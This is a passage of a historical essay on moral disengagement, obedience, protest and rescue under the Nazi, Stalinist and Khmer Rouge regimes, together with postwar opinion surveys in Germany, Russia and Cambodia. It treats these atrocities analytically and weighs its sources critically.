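The psychologist Albert Bandura argued that people usually keep their moral standards but find ways to stop applying them, which he called moral disengagement. They use mild words for what they do, pass responsibility to a superior, share it among a group, blame the victims or regard them as less than human. In an experiment published in 1975, his volunteers gave stronger shocks to people they had heard described as animals. Bandura would predict that killing gets harder when such excuses fail, as happened to the policeman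 who found himself facing a mother from Kassel. Trapp offered an excuse in advance when he spoke of German children being bombed. But people also invent excuses afterwards, so the explanation a policeman gave in 1964 may not be what enabled him to shoot in 1942.

In *Virtuous Violence* (2014), the anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai argue that people commit most violence because they feel it is morally required, whether to protect their group, punish a wrong or uphold authority. If so, we would expect killers to feel that they are doing right, and to feel guilty about holding back. Himmler's speech at Posen fits this account well, and so does the policeman who believed that all Jews were criminals. Most of the men at Józefów fit it only if they felt a duty to share an ugly job with their comrades. They may well have felt that duty, but it didn't require them to believe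 that the Jews deserved to die.

### Officers with quotas

Soviet secret police officers in 1937 and 1938 had chosen their profession, and most belonged to the party. The procedures of Order No. 00447 fit Milgram's account of obedience and Bandura's account of moral disengagement, since the victims were names in a file and the order called those to be shot the "first category". But regional chiefs also asked for higher quotas, which showed initiative as well as obedience.

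Fear may explain the initiative as well as belief does. In his memoir, the police officer Mikhail Shreider says that Eduard Salyn, the police chief in Omsk, objected at a conference in July 1937 to fixing the number of victims in advance, and that Yezhov called him an enemy on the spot. Shreider wrote decades later and may have embellished the scene, but the police did arrest Salyn that August and shot him the following year. The purges of those two years also caught more than 2,000 other state security officers. Zeal did not guarantee safety, since some of these officers had worked very hard at arresting people, but open reluctance was more dangerous.

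When Stalin ended the mass operations, the state put some of the officers on trial for breaking the law. In Ukrainian cases studied by the historian Lynne Viola, some defendants said they had obeyed orders, believed they were fighting enemies and feared their superiors. All of this may have been true. However, interrogators who had written prisoners' confessions knew that the confessions were false. They could still believe that former kulaks were dangerous as a class, but not that each prisoner had committed the crimes he confessed to.

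### The staff of S-21

S-21 was a prison in a former school in Phnom Penh where the Khmer Rouge interrogated supposed traitors, many of them their own cadres. Its staff tortured prisoners until they confessed and named accomplices, then killed them. At least 12,000 people died, and only a handful are known to have survived. Its director, Kaing Guek Eav, known as Duch, was a former mathematics teacher. Most of the guards were in their late teens or early twenties and came from poor peasant families.

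Duch is a good example of an engaged follower. He wrote detailed comments on the confessions and told interrogators what to look for. His guards are much harder to judge. A guard who fell asleep or let a prisoner commit suicide could be arrested, and the prison killed well over a hundred of its own staff, by some estimates several hundred. Him Huy, a guard who later admitted taking part in executions, said he would have died if he had refused. He had an obvious reason to say so, but the prison's records make his claim believable.

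The historian David Chandler used Milgram's and Browning's work to interpret S-21, the Khmer Rouge prison, and concluded that ordinary people elsewhere could have done what its staff did. He may be right, but the staff's obedience is poor evidence for this, because fear alone would have produced it. Their excessive violence does not settle the matter either, since an interrogator was in danger if he got no confession or if he beat a prisoner to death too soon. The teenagers on the staff had also been through war and the party's self-criticism meetings, and had much less experience of the old moral rules than a 39-year-old Hamburg docker in the police battalion Browning studied.

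We therefore cannot simply apply an explanation based on Battalion 101 to the other two countries. The men at Józefów could refuse with little penalty, so most of those who shot showed that they cared more about their reputation among their comrades, or about avoiding the trouble of deciding for themselves, than about a stranger's life. Guards at S-21 risked death if they refused, so their obedience shows only that they did not want to die. The surviving evidence is also uneven, because German refusers lived to tell prosecutors about it, whereas a Cambodian guard who refused would probably have been killed, leaving a file and a photograph but no testimony.

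### How many willing people did a regime need?

German investigators have catalogued more than 333,000 people who served in camps, ghettos, execution squads and other institutions of killing. The list includes non-Germans and people who did not kill. Even if everyone on it had been German, they would have been fewer than one in 200 of the 80 million Germans Himmler spoke of at Posen. The Soviet police used even fewer people to do the shooting. At Butovo, outside Moscow, a squad of no more than about a dozen men shot more than 20,000 people in a little over a year.

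A regime also needed clerks, drivers, railwaymen and informers, who far outnumbered the killers. They could do their work without hating anybody or knowing exactly where it led. The regime needed the rest of the population only not to interfere. Changed public norms had largely ensured this in Germany, as armed force had in Cambodia.

None of the regimes had to convert most of its killers, let alone the rest of the population. At Józefów a few enthusiasts and a larger number of men who disliked the job were enough. When the shooting went too slowly, the officers fetched another company from the market place. Men who refused avoided killing but seldom saved anyone, because the regime could nearly always find somebody else to do it. In 1941 a police commander named Bernhard Griese travelled to Königsberg to get a written order exempting his battalion from shooting 365 Jews. By the time he came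 back, the SS security service had shot the Jews.

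## Where did moral norms hold out?

Unlike the policemen who refused to shoot, people who objected together sometimes saved lives. In a few cases they made a dictatorship stop or postpone something it had already begun.

### Bishop Galen and the asylum killings

On 3 August 1941 Clemens von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster in north-west Germany, told his congregation that officials were listing asylum patients in Westphalia and having them killed. He said he had reported this to the authorities as murder, which it still was under the penal code. He also asked who would be next, and mentioned invalids, the old and soldiers who came home badly wounded.

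According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *German Bishop Condemns the Killing of People with Disabilities*, people printed and passed on thousands of copies of Bishop von Galen's sermon. The authorities persecuted some of the priests who read it from their pulpits, but they left Galen alone. Official letters in German History in Documents and Images' *Excerpt from Bishop von Galen's Sermon (August 3, 1941)* show that some officials wanted to hang him. Goebbels feared that the government would then lose the support of Münster, and perhaps of all Westphalia, for the rest of the war, and his view prevailed.

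On 24 August Hitler ordered the central killing programme to stop. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *"Euthanasia" Killings* attributes this only partly to Galen. The planners had just reached their target of about 70,000 patients killed. Families had also been complaining for months about death notices that made no sense. One blamed appendicitis for the death of a man whose appendix had been removed years before. The separate programme for killing disabled children never paused, and doctors went on killing adults too, so by most estimates more patients died after the halt than before it. Galen's protest ended the gassing of asylum patients and forced the killers to be more discreet, but nobody can say how many lives it saved.

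Galen had known about the killings for about a year before he spoke. His two previous sermons that summer were about the Gestapo's seizure of Church property. On 14 September he wrote a letter endorsing Hitler's war against "Judeo-Bolshevism", and he made no comparable protest when the deportation of German Jews began the following month. He showed great courage in publicly defending the rule against killing the innocent, but he did so on behalf of Germans whose families attended his churches.

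### The Rosenstrasse protest

On 27 February 1943 the Gestapo began rounding up the last Jews who worked in German factories. In Berlin it crammed about 8,000 people into barracks, synagogues and a ballroom. It moved some 2,000 of them, mostly men with non-Jewish wives, to a Jewish community building on Rosenstrasse. Their relatives gathered outside for about a week. They brought food, asked for news and walked up and down. When the police ordered them away, they hid in doorways and came back. The Gestapo released most of the prisoners between 5 and 9 March.

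In *The Factory Action and the Events at the Rosenstrasse in Berlin*, Gruner thinks the witnesses who remembered about 150 people at a time are nearer the truth than the many accounts of 6,000 women facing down SS machine guns. He reasons that a few dozen people could have slipped into doorways in a street 150 metres long, but thousands could not. He traces the 6,000 version to a magazine article of December 1945 and a diary whose writer had probably not been there.

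Gruner also argues that the Gestapo never planned to deport these prisoners. Guidelines of 20 February exempted Jews in mixed marriages from deportation. Four days later, the Gestapo in Frankfurt an der Oder ordered officials to remove them from the factories and send them home, unless there was some other reason to arrest them. On 4 March Eichmann assured a Catholic bishop that the Catholics among the prisoners would go free. Gruner thinks the Gestapo held the men mainly to pick new staff for Berlin's Jewish organisations, because it was about to deport the existing employees. More than 200 people from mixed marriages got such jobs.

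Stoltzfus (2008), in *Historical Evidence and Plausible History*, replies that the protest remains the most plausible reason for the release, and that the leadership gave way for tactical rather than moral reasons. His best evidence is Goebbels's diary entry of 6 March, in which Goebbels complained that a crowd had taken the Jews' side and claimed to have ordered a pause in the deportations because the moment was so critical. Gruner answers that Goebbels could hardly give orders to the police and was writing for posterity.

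Gruner has better documents on what the Gestapo intended, but they don't show what it would have done if nobody had protested, because local officers did not always follow orders. For example, the Gestapo sent 25 of the Rosenstrasse men to Auschwitz on 6 March, then brought them back to a labour camp near Berlin about two weeks later.

Even if Gruner is right, the loyalty of these families had protected the prisoners before anyone gathered in the street. At the end of 1942 the government shelved a plan to dissolve mixed marriages by force, partly because it reasonably feared unrest among the non-Jewish relatives. Stoltzfus and Paldiel write in *Berlin's Unsung Female-Led Protest* that more than 90 percent of the non-Jewish partners refused to divorce, although they lost friends and jobs by staying and could have obtained a divorce simply by asking. About 16,700 Jews in such marriages were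 still living in Germany at the start of 1943. The government did order their deportation in January 1945, and it sent about 1,600 people to the Theresienstadt ghetto before the war ended.

The protesters in Rosenstrasse wanted their own relatives back. In the same week the Gestapo deported about 7,000 other Jews from Berlin, and there is no record of a similar protest for them. About 4,000 people escaped the round-up, many because a foreman, a colleague or even a policeman had secretly warned them. Soldiers inspecting one factory told Walter Besser, a Jewish forced labourer, to go into hiding, and returned two weeks later with the exact date of the round-up. He survived the war, but the Gestapo caught many of the others who had escaped.

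### Denmark, Bulgaria and the Netherlands

The same German officials tried to deport Jews from nearly every country under German influence, with very different results.

| Territory | Jews living there | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | About 7,800 | About 7,200 escaped to Sweden; the Germans deported about 470, most of whom survived |
| Bulgaria, pre-war borders | About 48,000 | No deportations to the death camps |
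| Thrace, Macedonia and Pirot, under Bulgarian occupation | About 12,000 | Bulgarian police handed over 11,343, almost all of whom the Germans killed |
| Netherlands | About 140,000 | The Germans deported about 107,000, of whom about 5,000 returned |

Germany occupied Denmark in April 1940 but let the Danish government stay in office, partly because it wanted Danish food without having to garrison the country heavily. Danish ministers refused to introduce anti-Jewish laws. This arrangement broke down in August 1943 after strikes and sabotage, and the German envoy, Werner Best, proposed deporting the Jews. On 28 September a German diplomat, Georg Duckwitz, told Danish politicians when the arrests would begin. When the police came on the night of 1 October, they found fewer than 300 Jews at home. Over the next few weeks Danes hid the others in hospitals, churches and summer houses, and fishermen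 took them across the strait to Sweden.

Most Danes evidently still saw the Jews as fellow citizens, but they were also unusually lucky. Sweden was only a few kilometres away and had publicly offered to take the refugees. German patrols made little effort to stop the boats, and Best himself may have wanted the Jews to escape, so that he could report the country free of Jews without provoking the Danes further. The rescue also did not depend on everyone involved acting out of conscience, as some fishermen charged very high fares.

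Bulgaria was Germany's ally and had passed its own anti-Jewish law. In February 1943 its government secretly agreed to hand over 20,000 Jews. Bulgarian police first arrested Jews in the occupied territories, and the government planned to take the rest from Bulgaria itself. People in Kyustendil found out and went to Dimitar Peshev, the deputy speaker of parliament, who came from the town. On 9 March he and several colleagues confronted the interior minister, who postponed the deportations from Bulgaria itself. Peshev then got 42 other deputies, most of them government supporters, to sign a letter of protest, and he lost his post for it. Orthodox bishops also protested. King Boris, who had begun to doubt after Stalingrad that Germany would win, never allowed the postponed deportations to go ahead.

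Peshev had voted for the law that took away Jews' rights, but he was not willing to have his neighbours sent to their deaths. In the same month that the government spared Bulgaria's own Jews, it deported the Jews of Thrace and Macedonia, who were not Bulgarian citizens. Far fewer people in Sofia spoke up for them, though Metropolitan Stefan, the bishop of Sofia, appealed to the king after seeing one of their trains.

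The Dutch protested earlier than the Danes or the Bulgarians. In February 1941, after German police had seized about 400 young Jewish men in Amsterdam, workers there went on strike. The Germans shot several people and broke the strike within three days. In July 1942 the churches sent the occupiers a telegram against the deportations, and the Germans offered to spare Jews who had converted to Christianity if the churches kept quiet. The Catholic bishops had the telegram read out at Mass anyway, and the Germans arrested Catholic converts in retaliation. The Germans ran the country directly, with obedient Dutch officials and a very thorough population register, so they had less to lose by refusing the protesters' demands.

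### Religious minorities as rescuers

About a quarter of Dutch Jews survived, but their chances varied from place to place. The sociologist Braun (2016), in *Religious Minorities and Resistance to Genocide*, looked at where rescuers lived, whereas earlier explanations had often focused on their personalities. He proposed that minority groups are more likely to protect another group from persecution.

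The Netherlands is a good place to test whether Catholic teaching or minority status led people to hide Jews, because Catholics were the majority in the south and Protestants in most of the north. If Catholic teaching mattered, Jews living near Catholic churches should have evaded deportation more often everywhere. If minority status mattered, Catholic churches should have helped in Protestant regions and Protestant churches in Catholic ones. Braun mapped the homes of 93 percent of Dutch Jews, recorded who had evaded deportation, and measured how close they had lived to each kind of church. Those who lived near a minority church were more likely to escape, whether it was Catholic or Protestant.

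Towns with flourishing minority churches may simply have been more tolerant, so Braun ran two further tests. He compared Jews within the same municipality, who lived under the same mayor and police. He also used distance from the city of Delft, from which Catholic missionaries had worked outwards after the Reformation. That distance helps predict where Catholic minorities lived in 1940 for reasons unconnected with the war. The pattern held in both tests.

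Braun (2019), in *Protectors of Pluralism*, found the same pattern in Belgium. He also compares two Dutch towns of similar size. In one, where Catholics had organised a rescue network, 42 percent of the Jews survived, compared with 22 percent in the other, which had no such network. The comparison shows what a network could achieve, but the towns may have differed in other ways, and it does not measure the average effect of living near a minority church.

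Braun thinks minorities had both a motive to hide people and an advantage in doing so. They depended on tolerance themselves, so they could more easily imagine being persecuted next. Hiding people required many helpers, any of whom might talk, but members of a small congregation knew and trusted one another and had few close ties to outsiders. A Catholic farmer in a Protestant district could ask his priest for a safe address without the whole village hearing of it, while a Catholic in the south had no way of knowing which of his many fellow parishioners sympathised with the Germans. Carter-Chand (2021), in *Review of Robert Braun, Protectors of Pluralism*, credits him with overturning much of the conventional wisdom about rescue.

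### The peasant revolts of 1930

The largest protests against any of the three regimes took place in Soviet villages. The secret police counted 13,754 mass disturbances in 1930, with more than two million participants. Roughly half were over collective farms, about 2,300 were attempts to prevent the arrest or deportation of neighbours, and about 1,500 were over churches and priests. Most participants were defending their own cows and seed grain, but in some villages people still believed, despite the campaign against kulaks, that they should not let officials take their neighbours away.

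In about 3,700 of these disturbances, nearly all the protesters were women. They surrounded barns to take back their animals, pulled the locks off churches and blocked the carts that were taking families away. Lynne Viola argues that this was partly calculated. Officials thought peasant women were ignorant and hysterical, and so were less likely to charge them with counter-revolution. The men often stood back and stepped in only if somebody hit the women.

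On 2 March 1930 *Pravda* published Stalin's article "Dizzy with Success", which blamed local officials for forcing peasants into collective farms. Peasants then left in such numbers that the share of households in collective farms fell from more than half in early March to under a quarter by the summer. The police counted about 1,000 disturbances in February and 6,500 in March, so much of the unrest came after the article, when peasants waved copies of the newspaper at officials who would not let them leave. Stalin probably retreated as much because he feared losing the spring sowing as because of the February protests.

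The retreat lasted about six months. By the summer of 1931 more than half of all households were in collective farms again, and that year the police deported about twice as many people labelled kulaks as in 1930. The peasants did win one lasting concession, the right of each household to keep a garden plot and a cow.

### The Cham revolts and secret prayer

The Cham are a Muslim minority in Cambodia, many of whom lived in their own villages along the Mekong. In 1975 the Khmer Rouge closed their mosques, collected their Qurans, made women cut their hair, and ordered people to eat pork. That autumn two villages in the east, Koh Phal and Svay Khleang, rebelled. The police in Svay Khleang had been arresting religious leaders and other men for months. The villagers had swords, knives and very few guns. The army shelled them, and the fighting was over within days.

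After the revolts failed, the authorities emptied both villages and scattered the survivors among Khmer communities to prevent another revolt. In 1977 and 1978 the regime killed large numbers of Cham, and the ECCC later convicted Nuon Chea of genocide against them. Kiernan estimates that about 90,000 of 250,000 Cham died under the Khmer Rouge. The party was suppressing Islam before the revolts, so the revolts did not cause the persecution, but they probably convinced local leaders that the Cham were enemies.

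Under the Khmer Rouge, people practised their religion in secret. Cham survivors describe praying silently in bed or while working in the fields, and burying Qurans. Some Buddhists hid statues and whispered prayers for the dead. Their convictions survived even though the government had abolished every public sign of them, but secret prayer could not hinder the regime.

### Why some protests worked

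Nearly all these people could rely on a group that the rulers had not taken over, whether a church, a parliament, a village or a family. That support solved the problem in Granovetter's model, in which nobody speaks if the police remove whoever would speak first. Galen spoke first, and the police did not dare arrest him. But having such a group did not guarantee success, since the Cham had mosques and close-knit villages and still lost.

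People also had to know what was happening. Germans could protest about the asylum killings because relatives received the urns, and Peshev could act because somebody had leaked the plan. Stalin's police carried out Order No. 00447 in secret, so crowds had nothing definite to oppose. But Germans watched Jews leave for the trains in daylight and mostly did nothing. Knowledge helped only when onlookers thought they had a duty to protect the victims, such as patients from Catholic families, husbands, or Jews with Bulgarian citizenship. The Dutch rescuers are the main exception, since they hid people of another faith, and the Danes were unusual in counting nearly all the Jews in the country as their own. Older local attitudes could also weaken propaganda, and some antisemitic broadcasts backfired because of them.

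The clearest difference between the successes and the failures is what the rulers needed. Hitler needed Catholic soldiers and workers, Stalin needed a harvest, and Germany wanted food from Denmark and an alliance with Bulgaria. The Khmer Rouge needed nothing from the Cham that they could not take by force. Governments usually went back to what they had been doing once the need passed or they found a quieter method. The cases are few, however, and people remember successful protests better than those the police quickly broke up, so the real rate of success must have been lower than this selection suggests.

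### Clubs and the rise of the Nazi party

Weimar Germany's many independent associations seem to have helped the Nazis, although one might expect such groups to make a country safer. *Bowling for Fascism* (Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth, 2017) counted 22,127 clubs in the surviving 1920s city directories of 229 towns and compared the counts with a sample of Nazi membership cards. Between 1925 and January 1933, about 35 people per 1,000 inhabitants joined the party in towns with more clubs than the median, and about 28 in towns with fewer.

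Larger towns, Catholic towns and towns with many industrial workers tended to have both fewer clubs and fewer Nazis. After allowing for this, Satyanath and colleagues estimate that towns with one standard deviation more clubs per head had at least 15 percent faster entry into the party. The link holds for clubs of chess players, hikers and animal breeders as well as for veterans' clubs, where it is less surprising. Where records survive, towns that had sent delegates to left-wing democratic congresses in 1848 had more clubs in the 1920s, so the link did not arise simply because nationalists had founded more clubs.

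Clubs helped the Nazi Party recruit because people trusted those they met there. Emil Wissner, a salesman in Marburg who had belonged to gymnastics clubs since 1904, joined the party in 1929 and recruited many of his fellow members. Someone who thought the Nazis were thugs might change his mind when he learned that a man he had exercised with for years had joined them. This is hard to reconcile with the theory, which Arendt shared, that totalitarian movements grow among people who have lost their social ties. But the club directories don't list how many members each club had, and they cannot show how often recruitment happened in this way.

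Satyanath and colleagues did not count religious associations, so their finding does not contradict Braun's. A choir had no teaching of its own about whom it was acceptable to kill, and Nazis could join or chair it. The Catholic Church had its own doctrine, hierarchy and, until 1933, political party, and Catholics were slower than Protestants to join the Nazis.

The link between clubs and Nazi recruitment also depended on how stable the state government was. In German states with unstable governments, the Nazis recruited much faster where there were more clubs. In the more stable states outside Prussia there was no such link, and in Prussia it was too weak to distinguish from chance. The same democratic coalition governed Prussia for most of the period from 1919 to 1932, and its interior ministry banned uniforms and Nazi marches and for long periods barred Hitler from speaking. In July 1932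 the national government removed Prussia's government by decree.

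## What happened to attitudes after the regimes ended?

After Germany surrendered in May 1945, killing Jews was again treated as murder, and most Germans behaved as if it always had been. Some reservists of Police Battalion 101 returned to their old trades, and others stayed in the Hamburg police. In her 1965 lectures, Hannah Arendt said that the moral order had collapsed twice, the second time when Hitler fell, and that the sudden return to normality "can only reinforce our doubts". People who drop the rule against killing because their neighbours have, and readopt it for the same reason, are following their neighbours both times. In a passage quoted in the Hannah Arendt Center's *Daring to Judge* (2018), Arendt trusted doubters, who were used to making up their own minds, more than people who simply hold fast to moral norms.

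We cannot tell from Germans' good behaviour after 1945 whether Arendt was right, because the quick return could also mean that most of them had only been hiding their disapproval of murder, as in Kuran's model of preference falsification. Their opinions are more useful evidence. If Arendt was right that people changed their morals as they would their table manners, they should have adopted all the new rules together, including those about Jews.

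### What Germans told American interviewers

From the autumn of 1945, the American military government surveyed Germans in its zone, in the south of the country, and in Berlin. It repeatedly asked, "Was National Socialism a bad idea, or a good idea badly carried out?" German History in Documents and Images' *Trends in Attitudes toward National Socialism* gives these results:

| Date of survey | Good idea, badly carried out | Bad idea |
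|---|---|---|
| November 1945 | 53% | 41% |
| July 1946 | 42% | 48% |
| August 1947 | 55% | 35% |

*Public Opinion in Occupied Germany* (Merritt and Merritt, 1970) reports that the share of Germans in the American zone who called National Socialism a good idea badly carried out stayed at about 55 percent from August 1947 until the end of the occupation, while the share who called it a bad idea fell to about 30 percent.

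These figures are alarming, but the question did not define the "idea". History Today's *Good Times, Bad Times* notes that as late as 1951, almost half of West Germans in one survey picked 1933–39 as the time when Germany had done best. They associated those years with jobs and order. Someone who thought of National Socialism this way could have seen the murder of the Jews as the worst part of how a good idea was carried out. The question also offered no middle answer for people who had liked some of National Socialism.

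The Americans asked about Jews more directly in another survey. Of the respondents, 33 percent agreed that Jews should not have the same rights as "Aryans". Only 10 percent thought that a "pure German" who married a non-Aryan woman should be condemned, and 12 percent called the reports of German atrocities enemy propaganda. But 37 percent rejected the statement that exterminating Jews, Poles and other non-Aryans "was not necessary for the security of Germans". The wording probably confused some people, because they had to agree with a negative statement to condemn the killing, and it is hard to believe that more Germans supported extermination than opposed equal rights.

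In December 1946 the survey staff classed 21 percent of respondents as antisemites, another 18 percent as intense antisemites, and 20 percent as having little bias.

Germans had good reason to understate their Nazi sympathies in these surveys, because the army asking the questions could dismiss them from their jobs for having been Nazis. Only 12 percent said they had trusted Hitler to the end, and 35 percent said they never had, yet more than a third of voters had chosen his party in July 1932, when voting was still secret. Sympathy in 1946 may therefore have been higher than the surveys found. But nobody had asked Germans these questions in 1928, and Merritt and Merritt wonder whether Americans or French people would have answered some of them much differently.

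The survey staff tried to find out how much of this was due to Hitler. They told half of one sample that before the war "it was often said" that areas with large German minorities should rejoin Germany, and told the other half that "Hitler often said" so. In the first group, 36 percent recalled agreeing, compared with 39 percent in the second. For the claim that only international Jewry would profit from a war, the figures were 14 and 11 percent. The small differences show that Hitler's name did not put people off, but they do not support Merritt and Merritt's suggestion that he may have drawn on views people already held. Someone who had learned the opinion from Hitler in 1936 would have answered the same way as someone who had learned it from a grandfather.

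Merritt and Merritt guess, after reading all the surveys, that 15 to 18 percent of adults were still convinced Nazis just after the war. Many more had abandoned Hitler but did not accept Jews as equals. Germans returned immediately to the ban on killing, with foreign soldiers enforcing it, but many took far longer to see Jews again as people to whom they owed moral concern. Koonz's view that Germans had kept their morality but narrowed the group it covered fits the surveys better than Arendt's view that they had changed their morality as easily as table manners.

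### Why did West German opinion change later?

In 1952, the Allensbach polling institute asked West Germans whether it would be better for the country if no Jews remained there, and 37 percent said yes. The share fell to 29 percent in 1956 and 22 percent in a third poll, according to JTA's *Anti-Jewish Attitudes Are Declining in West Germany, Polls Show*. Support for dictatorship also fell. JTA's *85 Percent of Germans Say They Do Not Want Another Hitler* (1960) reports that in August 1960, 5 percent of West Germans wanted a man like Hitler in power again. Among men, the share had fallen from 14 to 6 percent in two years.

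The occupation by itself does not seem to have caused this, because the share of Germans calling National Socialism a good idea was no lower at the end of it than at the beginning. Their answers also depended heavily on events. In November 1945, when the Americans asked people to choose between National Socialism and communism, 19 percent chose National Socialism and 35 percent chose communism. By February 1949, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, about 40 percent chose National Socialism and only 3 percent chose communism. However, the occupiers did change the public norm, years before the polls showed much change in private opinion, by banning the Nazi party, licensing the newspapers and making it impossible to campaign openly for the old ideas.

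In December 1945, during the Nuremberg trial of the main Nazi leaders, 84 percent of respondents said they had learned something new from it. Most of them mentioned the concentration camps, and 23 percent mentioned the extermination of Jews and other groups. After the trial ended in October 1946, 78 percent thought it had been fair, and more people thought the sentences too mild than too harsh. But more people called National Socialism a good idea in the months after the trial than in the months before. People can easily condemn a small group of leaders without considering their own part. German History in Documents and Images' *OMGUS Survey of Trends in German Public Opinion 1945-47* reports that about seven in ten said the German people were not responsible for the war.

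Under denazification, the effort to remove Nazis from influential jobs, the Americans processed some 3.5 million cases and had dismissed about 292,000 people by early 1947. The share of respondents satisfied with the process fell from 57 percent in March 1946 to 34 percent that December, and to about a sixth by January 1949. The most common complaint was that it treated minor party members too harshly compared with major ones. But two-thirds of respondents in 1949 still thought it important to hold Nazi supporters to account.

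Besides studying Germans who had been children under the Nazis, Voigtländer and Voth compared modern attitudes across the former occupation zones. They found less antisemitism in the former British zone, where the authorities had concentrated on major offenders, than in the American one. This suggests that punishing minor offenders may have been counterproductive. But the zones also differed before the war, and the American one included Franconia, in northern Bavaria, where antisemitism had long been strong.

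Generational change is harder to dismiss. In August 1947, the people likeliest to call National Socialism a good idea were those under 30, at 68 percent. In 1960 most of those who wanted another Hitler were between 30 and 50, an age group that by then included nearly all the young adults of 1947. So a group that had grown up or come of age under the regime remained unusually sympathetic to it, and its children did not follow. (Even in 1996 and 2006, people born in the 1930s were more antisemitic than others.)

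Yet generations replace each other too slowly to explain the Allensbach figures. Between 1952 and 1956, roughly 6 percent of West German adults died, and young people equal to about 9 percent of the adult population came of age. Even if everyone who died had wanted the Jews gone and none of the new adults did, the share would have fallen only from 37 to about 30 percent. Such an extreme case cannot have happened, so most of the decline to 29 percent must have come from people who answered yes in 1952 but would not have done so four years later.

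West Germans lived through a period of fast economic growth under a democratic government, which made the 1930s look less like the best time Germany had known. Presumably, some changed their minds and others learned to hide their views from interviewers. In one poll, 22 percent favoured a Germany without Jews, 40 percent were undecided and only 38 percent said no. Landschaftsverband Rheinland's *Coming to Terms with the Past* reports that in June 1951 only 40 percent of West Germans had a favourable view of the men who had tried to kill Hitler on 20 July 1944.

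### The end of Stalin's terror

Stalin died on 5 March 1953, and the men who had served him began to dismantle his system within weeks. An amnesty at the end of March freed about 1.2 million prisoners, but few political ones. The police had accused a group of mostly Jewish doctors of murdering Soviet leaders. On 4 April *Pravda* announced that the doctors were innocent and that interrogators had used forbidden methods to make them confess. The Soviet government had rarely admitted in public that a confession was false.

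On 25 February 1956 Nikita Khrushchev, the new party leader, spoke for about four hours to a closed session of the party congress. He said that the police had tortured prisoners, made up plots, and arrested and shot 98 of the 139 members and candidate members of the Central Committee elected in 1934. Officials read the speech aloud at party and youth league meetings across the country. Listeners who had voted for the death penalty at factory meetings in 1937 learned from the same party that many of the condemned had been innocent.

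Khrushchev condemned the killing of innocent people mainly when the victims were loyal communists. He praised Stalin's fight against the kulaks' supporters and said nothing about the millions who had starved in 1932–33. He could hardly have gone much further without accusing himself, since he had run the party in Moscow in 1937 and in Ukraine from 1938. Many citizens did not welcome even this limited criticism of Stalin. In March 1956 crowds in Tbilisi, the capital of Stalin's native Georgia, demonstrated in his defence, and soldiers shot some of them dead.

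Mass killing stopped in the Soviet Union without a new party, a new doctrine or a foreign army. The camps and colonies held about 2.5 million people when Stalin died in March 1953 and fewer than a million by the end of the decade. The police went on imprisoning dissidents, and in 1962 troops shot strikers in Novocherkassk, but there were no more killing quotas. Soviet citizens could not have undergone a moral conversion between February and April 1953. The terror ended when the leadership stopped ordering it, because it had depended on those orders far more than on what the public believed.

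Beliefs changed more slowly. Lev Kopelev, who had taken grain from starving villages as a young man, left the camps in 1954 and rejoined the party after the state cleared his name two years later. The party expelled him in 1968 for defending dissidents, and his memoir condemning what he had done appeared only in the 1970s.

### Mistrust, turnout and Stalin's reputation

Several groups of researchers have studied whether Stalin's repression still affects attitudes today. In *Stalin and the Origins of Mistrust* (2022), the economists Milena Nikolova, Olga Popova and Vladimir Otrachshenko matched surveys from former Soviet countries to the locations of labour camps. People who lived near former camps trusted other people and public institutions less. The economists argue that those who had seen the camps became wary and taught their children to be wary. But the government put many camps in remote,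 harsh places with mines or timber, and ex-prisoners and guards often settled nearby, so people there may be less trusting for other reasons.

In *Stalin's Terror and the Long-Term Political Effects of Mass Repression* (2018), the political scientists Yuri Zhukov and Roya Talibova used millions of arrest records to compare communities across Russia. They found that places with more arrests had lower election turnout decades later. The police may have arrested more people in places that were already unusual, so Zhukov and Talibova also estimated the effect using railway routes and distances to the camps, which affected how easily the police could transport prisoners. The result was similar, and they found the same pattern in Ukraine.

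Rozenas and Zhukov's 2019 study of Ukraine comes closest to showing what people had been hiding. It compares political behaviour over eight decades in communities that the famine of 1932–33 had hit to different degrees. The worst-hit communities behaved more loyally than others while Moscow could punish opposition, but opposed Moscow more when that threat receded. This suggests that their earlier loyalty came from fear rather than a lasting change in attitude, and that families remembered what had happened.

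All three studies measure the effects of suffering or fear. Low trust near a former camp is not evidence that people there accepted Stalin's morality, and may be a sign that they rejected it.

Stalin's reputation has recovered considerably. The Levada Center, an independent Russian polling organisation, and its predecessor have long asked people to name the most outstanding figures of all times and nations. The share naming Stalin rose from 12 percent in 1989 to 38 percent in 2017 and 42 percent in spring 2025, the highest for anyone. Because "outstanding" need not mean good, a more relevant Levada question is whether the aims and results of Stalin's time justified the human losses. The share of Russians who thought they did, at least to some extent, rose from 25 percent in 2012 to 45 percent in 2015.

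Indoctrination in the 1930s cannot explain this change. Few Russians in 2015 had been adults under Stalin, and too few people die or come of age in three years to account for a rise of twenty points. During those years Russia annexed Crimea, and state television presented Stalin mainly as the leader who had won the Second World War. Some respondents may also have been careful about what they told interviewers. Agreeing that past deaths were worthwhile requires no action, and people who agree would not necessarily help with new ones. But the polls show that a public can learn in detail about a terror, condemn it, and come to excuse it a generation later.

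### Families and monks return in Cambodia

Vietnamese troops invaded Cambodia in late December 1978 and took Phnom Penh on 7 January 1979. Within weeks people all over the country left the cooperatives and walked home to look for parents, husbands and children. They cooked their own meals again, and some took revenge on local cadres. The new government, which Vietnam had installed, grouped households into farming teams, but over the next few years most farmers went back to working their own fields.

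Buddhism had less left to rebuild from after the Khmer Rouge fell. Cultural Survival's *Buddhism and Revolution in Cambodia* says there were about 65,000 monks and novices in the late 1960s and probably fewer than 100 monks in 1979, most of them in exile in Vietnam. A 1980 estimate was that the Khmer Rouge had executed five out of every eight monks. They had also decapitated or buried many statues of the Buddha and used temples as storehouses and prisons.

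Early in 1979 a delegation of monks came from Vietnam to reordain men whom the Khmer Rouge had forced out of the order. Festivals with monks resumed by 1980, and an official count in 1982 found 2,311 monks, of whom 800 had been monks before. The government had wanted to show that it was different from Pol Pot's, but in 1981 it began to restrict ordination to men over 50, saying the country could not yet feed many monks. It may also have feared an institution independent of the state. In 1984 the party had a congress of monks resolve to "completely discard unhealthy beliefs". In 1989 there were still about 6,500 monks, a tenth of the old number.

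Temples recovered much faster. By 1989 Cambodia had 2,400, compared with 3,369 before the war. The government had contributed no money until shortly before then, and ordinary people, most of them very poor, had paid for the buildings and new statues. Their donations are better evidence of conviction than poll answers would have been, because there was no official reward for giving. There were plainly still many believers, although the government limited the number of monks.

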